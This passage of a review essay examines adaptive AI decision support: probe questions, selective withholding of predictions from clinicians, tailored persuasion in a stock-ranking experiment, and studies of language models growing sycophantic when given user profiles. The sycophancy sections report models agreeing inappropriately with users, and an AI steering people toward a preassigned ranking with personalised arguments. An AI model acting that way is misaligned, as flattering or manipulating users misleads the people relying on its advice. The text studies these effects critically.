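new value = old value + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best value in the next situation − old value).

The step size *α* determines how much one observation can change the estimate, and *γ* determines how much later situations count. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set both *λ* and *γ* to 0. With these settings and a step size of 0.1, a correct answer would raise an old value of 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. To maximise learning, they set *λ* to 1 and *γ* to 0.99, so that later situations counted almost fully.

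The accuracy policy mostly gave recommendations with explanations when the AI was right and no help when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, the learning policy more often gave explanations alone or help on request, which both leave more of the thinking to the user.

In an experiment with 316 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly more correct answers than showing a recommendation and explanation every time. Participants high in need for cognition averaged 75% with the policy, better than the 59% they scored unaided and the 71% the AI scored alone. The result held in a second experiment with 964 people.

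Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no more than people who saw a recommendation and explanation every time. People high in need for cognition learned no more under the learning policy than under either alternative. In the larger experiment, neither group learned significantly more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy.

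Adapting to the user may have contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The accuracy policies for the two personality groups did not differ significantly, and both depended heavily on whether the AI was right, which the researchers had supplied from the answer key. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A system with this information could improve almost anyone's decisions by withholding wrong advice, even without a user profile.

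One side result complicates using overreliance as a measure of harm. Participants accepted more wrong advice when they saw only an explanation than with any other form of help, yet people low in need for cognition learned relatively well under a policy that used mostly explanations. A system designed only to reduce overreliance might therefore remove help that some users learn from.

### Finding overreliers with wrong advice

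A system that responds to overreliance has to measure it for each person. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) did this with probe questions, in which the system deliberately gives wrong advice to see whether the user accepts it.

Participants played doctors who had to treat as many sick aliens as possible in a 20-minute shift. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for getting from symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best and scored 1 point, while another might treat fewer of the symptoms and score half a point. The rest scored nothing. A timer suggested one minute per alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a half-point medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its recommendations scored about 0.70 points on average.

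Participants saw advice immediately, after giving their first answer, or not at all. Swaroop and colleagues counted any answer that matched a recommendation other than the best one as overreliance. This definition is broader than accepting wrong advice because it includes choosing recommended medicines that earned half a point.

In the first experiment, 147 people received a probe with every fourth alien during the first ten minutes. The researchers labelled the half with the higher overreliance rates in that period as overreliers. After two probes, which took six minutes on average, a statistical model predicted which half a person belonged to with 92% accuracy. Adding response time, general reliance on the AI and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

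Easy puzzles were significantly better probes than hard ones. Many people follow a wrong recommendation on a hard puzzle, but on an easy one mainly those who are not checking do. Whether the advice came before or after the first answer made no significant difference.

The 92% accuracy needs careful interpretation. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model was partly predicting its own input, because the overreliance rate it predicted covered the whole first half of the session, including the probes. The paper's introduction describes the result as a prediction of overreliance on subsequent trials, but the method section bases the label on the first half. The result doesn't show how well two probes predict a person's behaviour later in the same shift or on another day.

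Personality questionnaires were not a consistent alternative. Overreliers scored significantly lower on need for cognition and openness in the first experiment, but neither difference was significant in the second. However, overreliers reported putting in less effort in both experiments.

### A policy for overreliers and a policy for careful users

Swaroop and colleagues took their support policies from an earlier study of the same kind of task. For each situation, they chose the form of help with the highest accuracy and broke ties by speed. "Careful users" in the table are those with the lower overreliance rates.

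| Situation | Careful users | Overreliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI certain, easy puzzle | Advice after a first answer | Advice at once |
| AI certain, hard puzzle | Advice at once | Advice at once |
| AI uncertain, easy puzzle | Advice at once | No advice |
| AI uncertain, hard puzzle | Advice at once | No advice |

Showing careful users advice that is probably wrong can still save them time, because they work through part of the puzzle when they check it. An overrelier would accept the advice without checking.

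The second experiment tested these policies on 526 people. Everyone began with a random mix of the three forms of help. After the second probe, the system classified each person and switched to one of four policies. Scores are relative to the AI's own average, so 0.03 means that people scored 3 points in 100 above it.

| Policy after the second probe | Overreliers | Careful users | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
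| Personalised | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The policy meant for the other group | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Advice always at once | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Overreliers did significantly better under the personalised policy than under each of the others. Careful users showed no significant difference in accuracy, and participants as a whole showed no significant gain.

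Giving everyone the overreliers' policy would apparently have worked at least as well as personalising, and it would have needed no probes or profiles, although Swaroop and colleagues did not test this option directly. In the table, careful users scored 0.08 with the overreliers' policy and 0.05 with the policy designed for them. They also took about 40 seconds per alien with the overreliers' policy, instead of 51. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in score was not.

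That option depends on knowing when to withhold advice. As in the exercise study, "uncertain" here meant that the recommendation was wrong. With a less reliable signal, the policy for overreliers would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice. Careful users might then be better off seeing all the advice and checking it.

### How early adaptation may have made careful users less careful

In the second half of the shift, careful users under the personalised policy accepted 41% of the wrong recommendations they saw, compared with 18% for careful users under the random mix. The researchers had assigned people to policies at random, so the two groups started out alike.

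Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the system adapted before these people had learned to check its advice. Participants received no feedback during the shift, so they could spot a wrong recommendation only by working on the puzzle themselves. The random mix made them do this regularly, because it sometimes gave no advice and sometimes asked for an answer before showing it. After only about six minutes, the personalised policy showed careful users most advice immediately. Some still learned to check it, some ignored the AI, which slowed them down, and some began to accept whatever it recommended.

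The first experiment fits this account. Everyone had the random mix for ten minutes before the policy changed. Careful users then accepted about 22% of wrong recommendations under every policy, including the personalised one, which suggests that the extra practice had given them a lasting habit.

This exploratory analysis compares two experiments that classified people differently. The first used ten minutes of behaviour to identify who was careful, while the second used two probes and probably misclassified more people. Misclassification cannot easily explain the gap between 41% and 18% within the second experiment, because it would have affected both groups. Some of that gap may be a direct effect of the help, since people given the random mix still had to answer some puzzles before seeing the advice.

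Careful users who always saw advice immediately also came to rely on it more than those who got the random mix, so personalisation itself was not the problem. The personalised system's mistake was to treat carefulness as fixed. It classified someone as careful, gave her help that may have made her less careful, and did not test her again. Continuing to test users, or giving new users a longer period of varied help, might avoid this, but they would get more wrong or unhelpful advice along the way.

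### What clinicians do when advice is missing

Several of these policies protect the user by withholding advice. Designers of such systems often assume that a person who gets no advice will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. Selective prediction means withholding predictions that are likely to mislead. The system in this experiment did so in the same way for everyone, so the results are only indirect evidence about adaptive support.

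The clinicians treated written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), which can occur in any combination, and each needs different treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had marked at least one prediction as potentially harmful. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the marked ones with a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in that group had to confirm beforehand that the message expressed no view about the patient.

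The results below cover only the conditions with marked predictions. A false positive is an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative is a needed treatment that the patient did not get.

| | Correct treatment decisions | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Potentially harmful prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

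Wrong predictions led to more unnecessary treatments and more missed ones. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. Accuracy recovered only partly, remaining 7 points below the level without AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one in this condition, so a doctor or hospital could reasonably consider this a bad trade.

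The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to later errors. But tired clinicians would probably have made more mistakes of both kinds, and the false positives returned to their earlier level.

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, despite the confirmation they had given. Or the causes the AI mentioned may have come to mind more readily than those it left out. In an exploratory comparison, the false-negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

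If a system withholds advice for reasons that depend on the user as well as the patient, the lack of advice becomes harder to interpret. A radiologist who sees no prediction might conclude that the scan looks normal, that the model is uncertain, or that, by the system's estimate, she would do better alone. She might act differently in each case.

Modiste would detect part of this problem, because it estimates a user's unaided error rate from cases in which it withheld help. If withholding help made her less accurate, the estimate would rise. But Modiste counts every error as 1, so it would count five missed cancers the same as five unnecessary follow-up scans. For a clinical version, someone would have to choose different weights for different kinds of error.

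### When the truth arrives late or never

Like Modiste, the policies for exercises and aliens depended on an answer key. They needed it to learn which help worked and to recognise wrong advice. Even the clinicians' cases had reference diagnoses, which several physicians established afterwards by reviewing the patients' charts. A system in daily use has no answer key when the doctor makes her decision, and for many patients it never gets one.

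Some errors are also more likely than others to go unrecorded. When a radiologist recalls a woman after a mammogram, further tests may show within weeks whether she has cancer. If the radiologist does not recall her, a missed cancer may come to light years later, perhaps at another hospital. Suppose that in 100 similar cases with advice the radiologist misses 8 cancers and recalls 8 healthy women, and that in 100 cases without advice she misses 12 and recalls 6. Advice is better, with 16 errors against 18. But if the hospital learns of every unnecessary recall and only a quarter of the missed cancers, the system records 10 errors with advice and 9 without, so it would learn to withhold the advice. This is a particular worry because missed treatments were the errors that withholding advice failed to reduce in the experiment on selective prediction.

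To judge whether the system's help worked, a hospital could ask a panel of experts to review a sample of decisions. This would give better answers, but slowly and for few cases. Counting a recommendation as successful whenever the doctor accepted it would be much easier, but the system would then learn which form of help was most persuasive, and it could raise its score by increasing overreliance.

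Even if answers came promptly, evidence would accumulate slowly in a clinic. In the picture task, the right help could turn near-certain error into near-certain success, so a few dozen answers were enough. Suppose a doctor errs in 10% of a certain type of case with one form of help and in 5% with another. By the usual standards for a trial (80% power and a 5% significance level), detecting the difference would take about 430 cases with each form. A bandit algorithm can act on weaker evidence, but it will then often choose the worse help. By the time 860 similar patients have come through, the doctor may have gained experience and the provider may have updated the model, so the early records may no longer describe either one well.

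Even when the outcome of a financial decision is known, it can be a poor guide to whether the decision was good, because a reckless investment may double in value and a prudent one may lose money. A system that learned from a customer's monthly returns would favor whatever help it happened to give while the market was rising. To learn which help led to better decisions, it would need a standard for judging each decision at the time it was made, such as whether the customer could afford the possible loss.

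## Fitting explanations and arguments to the user's profile

After a system chooses what advice to show a user, it can fit the wording to her. It can change the level of the explanation, for instance by spelling out for a trainee what a specialist already knows. It can also change its style of speech and how it frames its arguments, as in the stock-ranking experiment. An explanation at the right level helps her judge the advice, whereas a well-chosen framing may only make her more willing to accept it.

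The main experiments below on explanations, style and framing used systems that did adapt to the user. The sycophancy studies gave language models real or invented user profiles but examined only the models' answers, so any effect on users' decisions is inferred.

### Explanations matched to expertise

In *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*, Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) adapted an AI's communication to clinicians' level of expertise. Simbo AI's *The role of personalized AI communication styles in reducing diagnostic errors* reports that, among the 52 clinicians who took part, less experienced ones made 39.2% fewer errors with a more assertive AI, and more experienced ones made 5.5% fewer with a more suggestive AI. Both groups also diagnosed faster, by factors of 1.38 and 1.37 respectively. Simbo AI promotes office automation to clinics,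 so its account of the benefits calls for some caution.

The reductions in errors are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A cut of 39.2% could mean going from 50 errors in 100 cases to about 30, or from 5 to about 3. With 52 clinicians divided by experience, a change of 5.5% could easily be due to chance. These figures alone also wouldn't show that matching matters unless junior clinicians did worse with the suggestive version, or senior clinicians did worse with the assertive one.

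It is also unclear how much the level of the explanation contributed. *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (FMCalisto, 2023), a post about an earlier version of this research, describes agents that adapt both "their tone and explanations" to the clinician's experience. If both change together, a trainee may do better because she understands the reasons or because a firm tone persuades her to follow advice that is usually right.

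A firm tone is risky for the inexperienced users who would get it. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* (2023) reports that wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers more than experienced ones in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. That system did not adapt to its users, but making wrong advice sound more certain is unlikely to help such readers reject it. People also tend to take a firm tone as a sign that the speaker is sure. If the system is firm because the user is a trainee, she can no longer judge from its tone how likely the advice is to be right.

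Research on systems that explain their advice in the same way to everyone gives some support for adapting the level of explanation to the user. In dermatology, researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations vary with the user's expertise, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three ways of presenting a system's output to clinicians: the result alone, the result with SHAP values (numbers that show how much each input contributed to a prediction), and a version with a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation. But the advice may be wrong, so explanations that make clinicians more willing to accept it could also increase overreliance.

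### An experiment with three defensible stocks

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues, introduced at the start, separates style from framing. Its 240 participants were US adults who had invested in the stock market before, and 92% held stocks at the time. They saw real market data for three pharmaceutical companies under invented names, along with one argument for and one against investing in each. Before and after talking to the AI (GPT-5.4), they ranked the companies as long-term investments, rated how likely they were to invest in each and explained their choice.

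Three stocks can be ranked in six ways. The researchers assigned the AI each ranking equally often, regardless of the participant's choice, and the AI presented the assigned ranking as its own judgement. It argued in the same six steps with every participant, from an opening statement of the ranking to a closing summary. It could use only the evidence participants could see. It occasionally reminded them that the decision was theirs and never asked them to change their ranking.

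Participants had filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and circumstances. For half of them, the AI matched its style to their personality, so a very extraverted person got an energetic, talkative assistant. Independently, for half of them, the AI framed its arguments around their lives. Each of these replies had to connect a point about the stocks to at least one fact such as the person's job, age, income or household, and values appeared as plain priorities, such as preferring an investment that lasts to a quick profit. This made four groups of 60. Even the AI with neither form of tailoring received the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the experiment measured what personal details added to an already responsive conversation.

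The table shows how many people changed their ranking. The figures for the separate groups follow from the totals that Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain style | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |
| Matched style | 26 of 60 (43.3%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| Both styles together | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 71 of 120 (59.2%) |

A changed ranking need not be closer to the AI's, so the researchers also measured distance. They counted how many places each stock would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, and added these up:

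*F*(*x*, *y*) = Σ | position of stock *s* in ranking *x* − position of stock *s* in ranking *y* |.

If a participant ranks the stocks B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, two stocks are each one place off, so the distance between the rankings is 2. If she then adopts the AI's ranking, the distance falls to 0 and she has moved 2 toward the AI. With three stocks, the distance is always 0, 2 or 4.

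With untailored arguments, people moved an average of 0.98 toward the AI's ranking, a little over a third of the initial distance. With tailored arguments, they moved an average of 1.48, more than half of that distance. In the statistical model, tailoring the arguments roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Only one person in the experiment ended up further from the AI's ranking than at the start.

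Matching the style had no detectable effect on this movement, which averaged 1.25 without matching and 1.22 with it. More people changed their ranking when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Style could still have an effect, since participants noticed the matched style much less than they noticed the tailored arguments, and a ten-minute conversation leaves little time for familiarity to build.

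Tailoring the arguments changed how participants ranked the stocks but did not measurably increase their stated willingness to buy them. Participants rated their likelihood of investing in each stock from 0 to 100. Over the conversation, the AI's top-ranked stock gained 27.6 points relative to its bottom-ranked stock with tailored arguments and 27.4 with untailored ones. No one was investing real money, and it is hard to say whether the rankings or the ratings would better predict what people do when they are.

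### Influence without a wrong answer

None of this shows that tailoring led anyone into error. The evidence supported several rankings, depending on how much an investor cares about growth, price and risk, and participants' first choices covered all six. Participants could not over-rely on the AI, because none of its advice was wrong. Someone who moved toward the AI may have ended up with a ranking that suited her better or worse than her first.

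But the design does show that the tailoring gave people no better reason to prefer the AI's ranking, because the ranking was fixed before the AI used any of their details. As an invented example, suppose one participant is a nurse nearing retirement who values security. The AI could tell her that Company A's broad range of drugs suits someone who will soon need her savings. If the researchers had assigned it a different ranking, it could have told her that Company C's lower price leaves her more room for error. Either argument would sound like a judgement about what is right for her.

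If people's first rankings reflected their priorities at all, moving toward a ranking assigned without regard to those priorities would, on average, make their rankings reflect them less. The conversation might have offset this by helping people understand the evidence, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure how well either ranking fitted a person's values.

Participants noticed when the AI tailored its advice to their situation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the degree of tailoring at 5.57 when the advice was tailored and 3.39 when it was not. They also felt more influenced by the tailored advice (5.20 against 4.46). Their ratings of the AI's intelligence, trustworthiness, likeability, correctness and response quality did not detectably change, and neither did their willingness to use it again. An additional analysis suggested that any effects on most of these ratings were small,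 though the researchers chose their cut-off for "small" after collecting the data, and the result for likeability was inconclusive. A bank that tested such an assistant with a satisfaction survey would probably see no sign that its customers were making different choices.

A notice saying that the advice is personalised may not protect users. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues in which a message persuaded people even though they knew a language model had written it to fit their personality. To discount the tailoring properly, a person would need to know what the argument would have been without it.

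Rahman and colleagues also report that people who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest toward it, while judging its ranking less correct. They take this as a sign that being sceptical of the AI does not mean resisting it. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because people who start further away have more room to move. When the researchers measured movement as a fraction of the available distance, the link with initial disagreement disappeared. The averages for movement and judged correctness could also reflect different people, with some moving toward the AI and others rejecting its ranking.

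### Investors with less experience

The researchers also compared the 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group felt more influenced (5.14 against 4.29) and gained more confidence in their rankings. A larger share of them changed their ranking (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not significant after correction. The more experienced investors felt less influenced even though they rated the AI higher on moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity.

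This analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reported expertise. It suggests that novices are more open to an AI's advice in general. The effect of tailoring did not reliably differ between the groups, so this experiment gives little support to a rule that would protect only inexperienced investors from tailored arguments.

### Mixed findings on personalised persuasion

Earlier research has not settled how much personal details add to persuasion. Some of the studies that Rahman and colleagues review found clear effects. Across 57 studies of printed health materials, versions tailored to readers' characteristics were better at changing health behaviour. Advertisements matched to people's inferred personality got more clicks and purchases. In short online debates, an AI given its opponent's demographic details shifted opinions more often than human debaters did.

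Political messages written for a reader's demographic and political profile were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Larger studies of conversations with AI found that a model's instructions and its training after the initial stage affected persuasion more than personalisation did, and that relevant facts and evidence were central to persuasion. Ruijten found that people liked a system better when its manner matched their personality, but the system was no more persuasive.

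The subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. A person's age and income have little bearing on whether a policy is a good one, but they are often real reasons for or against an investment. If so, findings from politics may understate what tailoring can do in financial advice. The choice of comparison also matters, because an AI that beats human debaters might have done so without the demographic details. Rahman and colleagues instead compared the same AI with and without them.

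### When the advice moves toward the user

The stock experiment kept the AI's recommendation fixed, so only the participants' judgments could change. Outside an experiment, a user's profile can also lead to sycophancy by shifting the model's conclusion toward the user's view.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice when given either the question alone or the question with an artificial conversation, the student's own conversation history, or a memory profile drawn from that history. They adapted a method by Cheng and colleagues that uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another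 language model judged whether each answer pointed to any wrongdoing by the person asking, and answers that did not were counted as agreement.

Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with memory profiles, but the students' full conversations increased its agreement by 25%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so access to a user's history does not always make a model measurably more agreeable.

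Some of the increase was unrelated to the user. Artificial conversations that contained no information about the student raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect could therefore occur in a product that keeps no user profile, and a provider that tested its model only with single questions would miss it.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation mirrored their own views. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were rated at least somewhat accurate by 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 45%. In those cases, mirroring was about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale.

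A model can be right to agree with a user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each from one of 953 invented users, and recorded in advance whether each message's claim was, for example, false or disputed. A language model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human graders about 92% and 93% of the time in two checks.

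The researchers gave each message to 14 models, with and without extra material:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The user's profile, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation of the same user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then long unrelated science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 |
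| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long unrelated science, maths and coding questions alone | −1.45 |

The controls suggest that the profile works because it fits the user, since neither someone else's profile nor a long text alone had a similar effect. But long personal conversations without a profile raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different user.

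Without extra material, the average rate was roughly 22%, so a matching profile made inappropriate agreement about a third more common. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, and was about the same at medium and high stakes. These numbers don't show how often deployed assistants give in to users, because the users were invented and the messages were written to provoke agreement. Neither study focused on medical or financial advice.

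How users wrote affected inappropriate agreement more than their profiles did. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when a message signalled that its writer did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the writer seemed open to it. A doctor who states a wrong diagnosis with conviction may therefore be less likely to be corrected than one who asks whether she has missed something.

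Training may add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for desirable qualities, and some criteria rewarded agreement. One criterion for user-centricity was to "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 such qualities, and trained it again on criteria for their opposites. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the criteria for the desirable qualities and 36.9% with the criteria for their opposites. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they expected this result, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

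### What tailoring is good for

Sound tailoring takes an investor's goals as given, because she is the authority on them, but leaves her predictions open to challenge. If she would rather accept lower returns than own shares in tobacco companies, an adviser can respect this without flattering her. But her confidence that a tobacco share will double in a year gives the adviser no reason to agree. A profile that stores "is optimistic about tobacco shares" next to "wants to retire at 60" makes it easy to confuse predictions with goals.

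Personal details can also make advice more relevant. Someone who needs her savings in three years has less time to recover from a loss, and an explanation that mentions this gives her a real reason to prefer safer investments. One test of such an argument is whether a different fact about the user would have changed the recommendation. In the stock experiment it would not have, because the researchers fixed the recommendation in advance.

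In medicine, the values that matter are mainly the patient's. A system might reasonably explain a drug's risks in more detail to a trainee than to a specialist, since both need to understand them. It would be harder to defend stressing the drug's convenience to a doctor who likes simple treatments and its effectiveness to one who likes aggressive treatments, because the system would be fitting its case for the same drug to each doctor's taste rather than to what the patient wants.

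Untailored advice is not neutral either. More than a quarter of the people who heard the stock-picking AI's untailored arguments changed their ranking, and a page of SHAP values suits a data scientist better than a nurse. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Among the studies that Rahman and colleagues review, conversations tailored to believers in conspiracy theories weakened those beliefs by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. A system that could argue a doctor out of a wrong diagnosis by addressing her particular reasons for it would be valuable. But the same skill does harm when the system is wrong, and a doctor who needs its advice usually can't tell whether she or the system is wrong.

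### Whether an echo can be a second opinion

A second opinion is useful because it might differ from the first. Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80% of cases. A system is also right in 80% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If they agree, the chance that she is right rises to 94%. Now suppose that in some share of cases the system repeats her view, whatever the evidence.

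| Cases in which the system repeats her view | Chance that she is right when it agrees | Share of her errors that it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 80% |
| Half | 86% | 40% |
| All | 80% | 0% |

If the system repeats a user's view half the time, its agreement is still some evidence that she is right, but weaker evidence than she would think if she believed the system was independent. It also misses more of her errors than an independent system would. Its disagreement is as informative as an independent system's, because it never disagrees when it is repeating her view. If it always repeats her view, consulting it makes her more confident without giving her any new evidence. An investor who asks about a share she already likes is in the same position.

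The user can avoid some of this by asking for advice before giving her own view. That may not be enough with a system that remembers her, because it could infer the diagnosis she is likely to make from how she described similar patients last month. Jain and colleagues found that mirroring in political explanations grew only when a model could infer the user's views. This suggests that such inference is a real possibility, though none of these studies tested it with doctors.

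A provider could have the model reach its recommendation without access to the user's opinions, and use her profile only to explain the result. The model would still need the facts of the case, such as a patient's allergies or an investor's debts, when making the recommendation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants might leave profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. This would address the problem of the model echoing the user's opinions, but not the effect of tailored arguments, since tailoring changed people's rankings in the stock experiment even though the recommendation did not depend on the user. To address that effect, Rahman and colleagues propose showing users an untailored version of the argument beside the tailored one, but their experiment did not test this.

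## How adaptation changes the roles of human and system

The statement that clinicians "remain responsible for all care decisions" assumes that the system advises and the human decides. This division of labour is too coarse to show what adaptation changes, because much of the work behind a decision comes before the final choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A single system can do each of these to a different degree, from not at all to entirely.

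For a doctor, the four steps are gathering information, working out which diagnoses and treatments are possible, choosing one and acting on it. Adaptation can affect the first three.

| Step | Support that is the same for everyone | What adaptation adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | The system shows every doctor the same findings | It selects the findings this doctor sees |
| Forming options | It lists and explains the options in one way | It selects which options to mention to her and how to explain them |
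| Choosing | It recommends, and she decides | It selects whether she gets a recommendation and which arguments come with it |
| Acting | She signs the report and orders the treatment | Nothing |

The doctor still makes the formal choice, but the system has more control over her options. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination tasks. With an adaptive system, one new task is keeping track of what it may be leaving out.

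Adaptation also gives the system tasks outside the four steps. The system assesses the user's competence, much as a senior doctor assesses a trainee's when deciding how closely to supervise her. Unlike a trainee, who usually knows who is supervising her and can object to the assessment, the user may not know that the system has assessed her. The system may also teach the user by choosing explanations she can learn from, or persuade her by choosing arguments that appeal to her.

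Engineers studied machines that model their operators long before chatbots could remember their users. In adaptive automation, the division of work between human and machine changes during the task. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human automation interaction research*, trace the origins of adaptive automation and review ways to classify an operator's "functional state", roughly how fit the person is for the task at that moment. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in a report for NASA, noted that research had focused on the early steps of sensing and acquiring information, and compared adaptive automation across all the steps.

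Researchers in this field call the right to change what the machine does "invocation authority". According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, the human or the computer can hold it, or they can share it, with either suggesting changes for the other to approve. Customisation leaves this authority with the user, while adaptation gives it to the system. If they shared it, a system that detected a doctor accepting wrong suggestions could propose hiding the doubtful ones and wait for her answer.

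### Dr Ames and Dr Byrne

An invented case shows what can happen when the system alone has this authority. Dr Ames reads a patient's brain scan after a fall, using software that marks suspected bleeding. The software has classed Ames as prone to accept wrong advice, so it hides any findings it is uncertain about. On this scan, its only finding is uncertain but correct. Ames sees no marks, misses the bleed and sends the patient home.

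Dr Byrne reads the same scan the next morning, as the hospital's routine second reader. He uses the same software, but it shows him uncertain findings. He sees the mark, looks more closely and catches the bleed. Neither doctor knows that their screens differ.

The rule that hid the finding could still reduce Ames's errors overall. Suppose that 100 patients in 2,000 have a bleed. The software marks 70 of the bleeds with confidence, marks 20 as uncertain and misses 10. It also puts an uncertain mark on the scans of 80 patients who have no bleed, so only one in five uncertain findings is right. For the 100 patients with uncertain findings, suppose Ames would make these errors:

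| | Missed bleeds | False alarms | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain findings shown | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Uncertain findings hidden | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Hiding the findings spares 36 patients a false alarm but leaves six more bleeds undetected. Hiding them does less harm overall only if a missed bleed is less than six times as bad as a false alarm, and many doctors would consider a missed bleed far worse than that. Whoever wrote the support policy counted all errors equally, and so treated the two as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Neither Ames nor her patient had any part in this medical judgement.

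The rule also changes what an unmarked scan means. The software marks 90 of the 100 bleeds on Byrne's screen but only 70 on Ames's, so his unmarked scans contain 10 bleeds and hers contain 30. If the manual gives the detection rate as 90%, that figure is wrong for Ames, and studying the manual carefully could lead her to trust unmarked scans too much.

The closest evidence is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed when the AI withheld doubtful predictions than when they worked without AI. To imitate an imperfect filter, the experiment made about 11% of the withheld predictions correct ones, so some clinicians were in a position like Ames's. But these clinicians saw a message saying that the AI was leaving the judgement to them, and they rated those cases as slightly harder than cases without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point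 scale). Ames got no message, so she had no prompt to take extra care. The experiment cannot show whether clinicians would miss more bleeds without a message than with one.

### When withheld advice still leaves a choice

Ames arguably had a real choice. The whole scan was in front of her, and she could have reported a bleed or asked a colleague. Doctors made meaningful decisions about scans before software marked them. Any usable display also has to leave something out, because a doctor who had to look at everything a computer could show her would overlook more.

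People often fail to consider an option that nobody mentions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating invented cases based on real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine of those started them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. With such a small comparison group, chance may explain part of the gap, and the displays did not adapt to the physicians. Still, the result suggests that a system can influence a decision just by selecting which options to mention.

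A choice remains meaningful if the user could realistically have found what the system withheld and had some reason to look for it. Ames could have found the bleed, but she had little reason to search for a faint one because she took the unmarked scan to mean that the software had found nothing.

If her screen showed "uncertain findings hidden" next to a button that revealed them, and she left them hidden, she would be much more responsible for the omission. The button would weaken the protection, since a doctor who accepts too much advice might press it every time. But she would at least know that the findings it revealed were uncertain.

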